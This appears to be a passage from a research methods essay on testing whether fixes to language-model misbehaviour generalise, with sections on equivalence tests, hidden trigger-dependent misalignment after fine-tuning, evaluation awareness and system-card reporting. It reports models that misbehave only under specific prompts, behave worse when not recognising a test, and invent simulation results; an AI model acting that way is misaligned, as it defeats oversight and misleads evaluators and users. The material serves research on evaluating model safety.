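After Nadaf's training-time fix, the model gave no misaligned replies to 83 groups of questions. Treating the roughly 2,100 replies as independent would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.14%. Nadaf instead counts each group as one observation, which gives a higher limit: up to 3.5% of similar groups could still produce a misaligned reply when sampled the same way.

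### Showing that a failure did not change

A fix may have changed a related failure even if a test finds no significant change. Suppose flattery falls from 20 of 100 replies to 15 of 100. The drop is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 5.5, so coverage could be as high as 78% or as low as −28%.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin within which a change would be too small to matter, then concludes that the failure stayed put only if the whole confidence interval, usually a 90% one, lies inside that margin. If the fix really has no effect, the number of prompts needed in each arm for an 80% chance of success is about

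*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

At a failure rate of 20%, this gives about 275 prompts for a margin of ten points and about 1,100 for a margin of five. Showing that a failure rate did not change can thus take more data than showing that it halved. Claims that two failures are separate depend on showing no change, so researchers should test them this way too.

Ong and colleagues ran an equivalence test on the cosine check for refusal. With at most 51 behaviours per model, they could not show that the correlation lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so they could not conclude that it was negligible.

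### Failures that are hidden instead of removed

A fix can pass all these tests and still leave the model able to misbehave in a situation the tests did not include. *Conditional misalignment* shows how easily this happens in experiments on changes to training, and the same lesson applies to testing direct changes to a model's internals.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA did not fall. When they changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

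The effect was larger with insecure code. Models trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation looked aligned in the standard test. But when a system prompt told them to answer inside a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31% of the time.

Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations worked much better. Afterward, a GPT-4o model that had first been trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without it. Even with the right system prompt, a test of 300 independent trials would miss a failure this rare about three times in ten.

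The trigger does not have to be an instruction to behave badly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They discarded one of the ten training runs because the model still adopted the persona without a system prompt. The other nine models rarely called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the training prompt. They also did so at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

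A developer should therefore test each neighbouring failure in several contexts, including prompts like the data that taught the model the failure and prompts like the examples used to build the fix. Instructions with the opposite meaning are also worth including. The developer should give the same prompts to the unfixed model and to a model trained on harmless data, because a prompt can cause misbehaviour by itself. In an experiment with insecure code, system prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant" did not make either of these comparison models misaligned, which is good evidence that the misbehaviour came from the training.

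Each extra context adds comparisons, but the correction for them grows slowly. Testing 30 failures in four contexts requires about 490 prompts per arm in each context, compared with 400 for a single context. Using more prompts does not remove the risk from contexts that nobody thought of.

For permanent fixes, the developer can also try to bring the failure back. They can add the old direction to the activations in increasing amounts. If misbehaviour returns at the same amount as in the unedited model, as it did after Nadaf's edit to the weights, the edit has probably hidden the failure. They can also recompute the direction in the edited model to check whether it has formed again. Finally, they could briefly retrain both the fixed model and a model that never had the failure on a little of the harmful data. If the fixed model learns the failure much faster, the fix probably did not remove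 it completely.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it does not think it is being tested. Another is that suspecting a test also helps it recognise misuse by real users. Until researchers can tell these explanations apart, a coverage test should include some prompts that look like ordinary use.

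### What developers report

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place to report coverage. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe several studies of model internals, but their published summaries don't give rates of untargeted failures before and after an internal fix.

Anthropic used interpretability mainly to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. The experiment that Mowshowitz quotes comes closest to a coverage test, because Anthropic changed one internal representation and measured many kinds of misbehaviour. But Anthropic ran it to check whether its evaluations could be trusted, and did not intend the change as a fix.

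Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a similar experiment. In another experiment, steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding environments. This change is a side effect of an internal intervention, but again it is not an example of a fix covering a related failure.

Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards to limit its help with developing frontier AI. According to the original system card, these safeguards would act without telling users, through methods such as changing prompts and adding steering vectors. Within 48 hours, Anthropic replaced them with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An important question about the initial version was whether steering the model to be less useful on one topic also made it less honest about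 its work. When Anthropic updated the card, it removed a footnote on the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguards.

Anthropic's later system cards concentrate on reading activations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section analysing the model's internals, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into text. In one case, the tool's output indicated that the model's activations encoded the fact that it had invented the results of a simulation. Such a tool could help detect hidden failures after a fix, but Anthropic did not use it for that here. Other developers may report more.

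### Turning a weak claim into a testable one

A developer might write, "Our sycophancy fix generalises to related behaviours." Almost any result would fit this claim, because it does not specify the model, the behaviours, the size of the effect or a comparison. Here is a testable version for the fix in the table of predictions, assuming that Gemma-3-12B now gives in on opinions in about 20% of replies:

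> We will use only conversations about facts to compute a direction in Gemma-3-12B and choose its layer and strength. We predict that subtracting the direction will cut the rate of giving in on opinions from about 20% to 10%. We will test this on 620 independent prompts per arm, and we predict that the 95% confidence interval for coverage will lie above 25%. We also predict that the reduction will be larger than with any of 19 random directions, and that a written instruction will not match the reduction without doing more damage. Flattery will change by less than five points, tested for equivalence on 1,100 prompts per arm. Acceptance of reliable corrections, now about 90%, will also stay within five points, and the text will remain coherent. Giving in on opinions will also fall in coding and customer-support conversations, and when the system prompt tells the model to be agreeable. We will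 report the reverse transfer and a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B whatever the results. If coverage is below 25%, or the model stops accepting reliable corrections, we will withdraw the claim.

If the true coverage is 50%, 620 prompts per arm give an 80% chance that the whole interval will lie above 25%.
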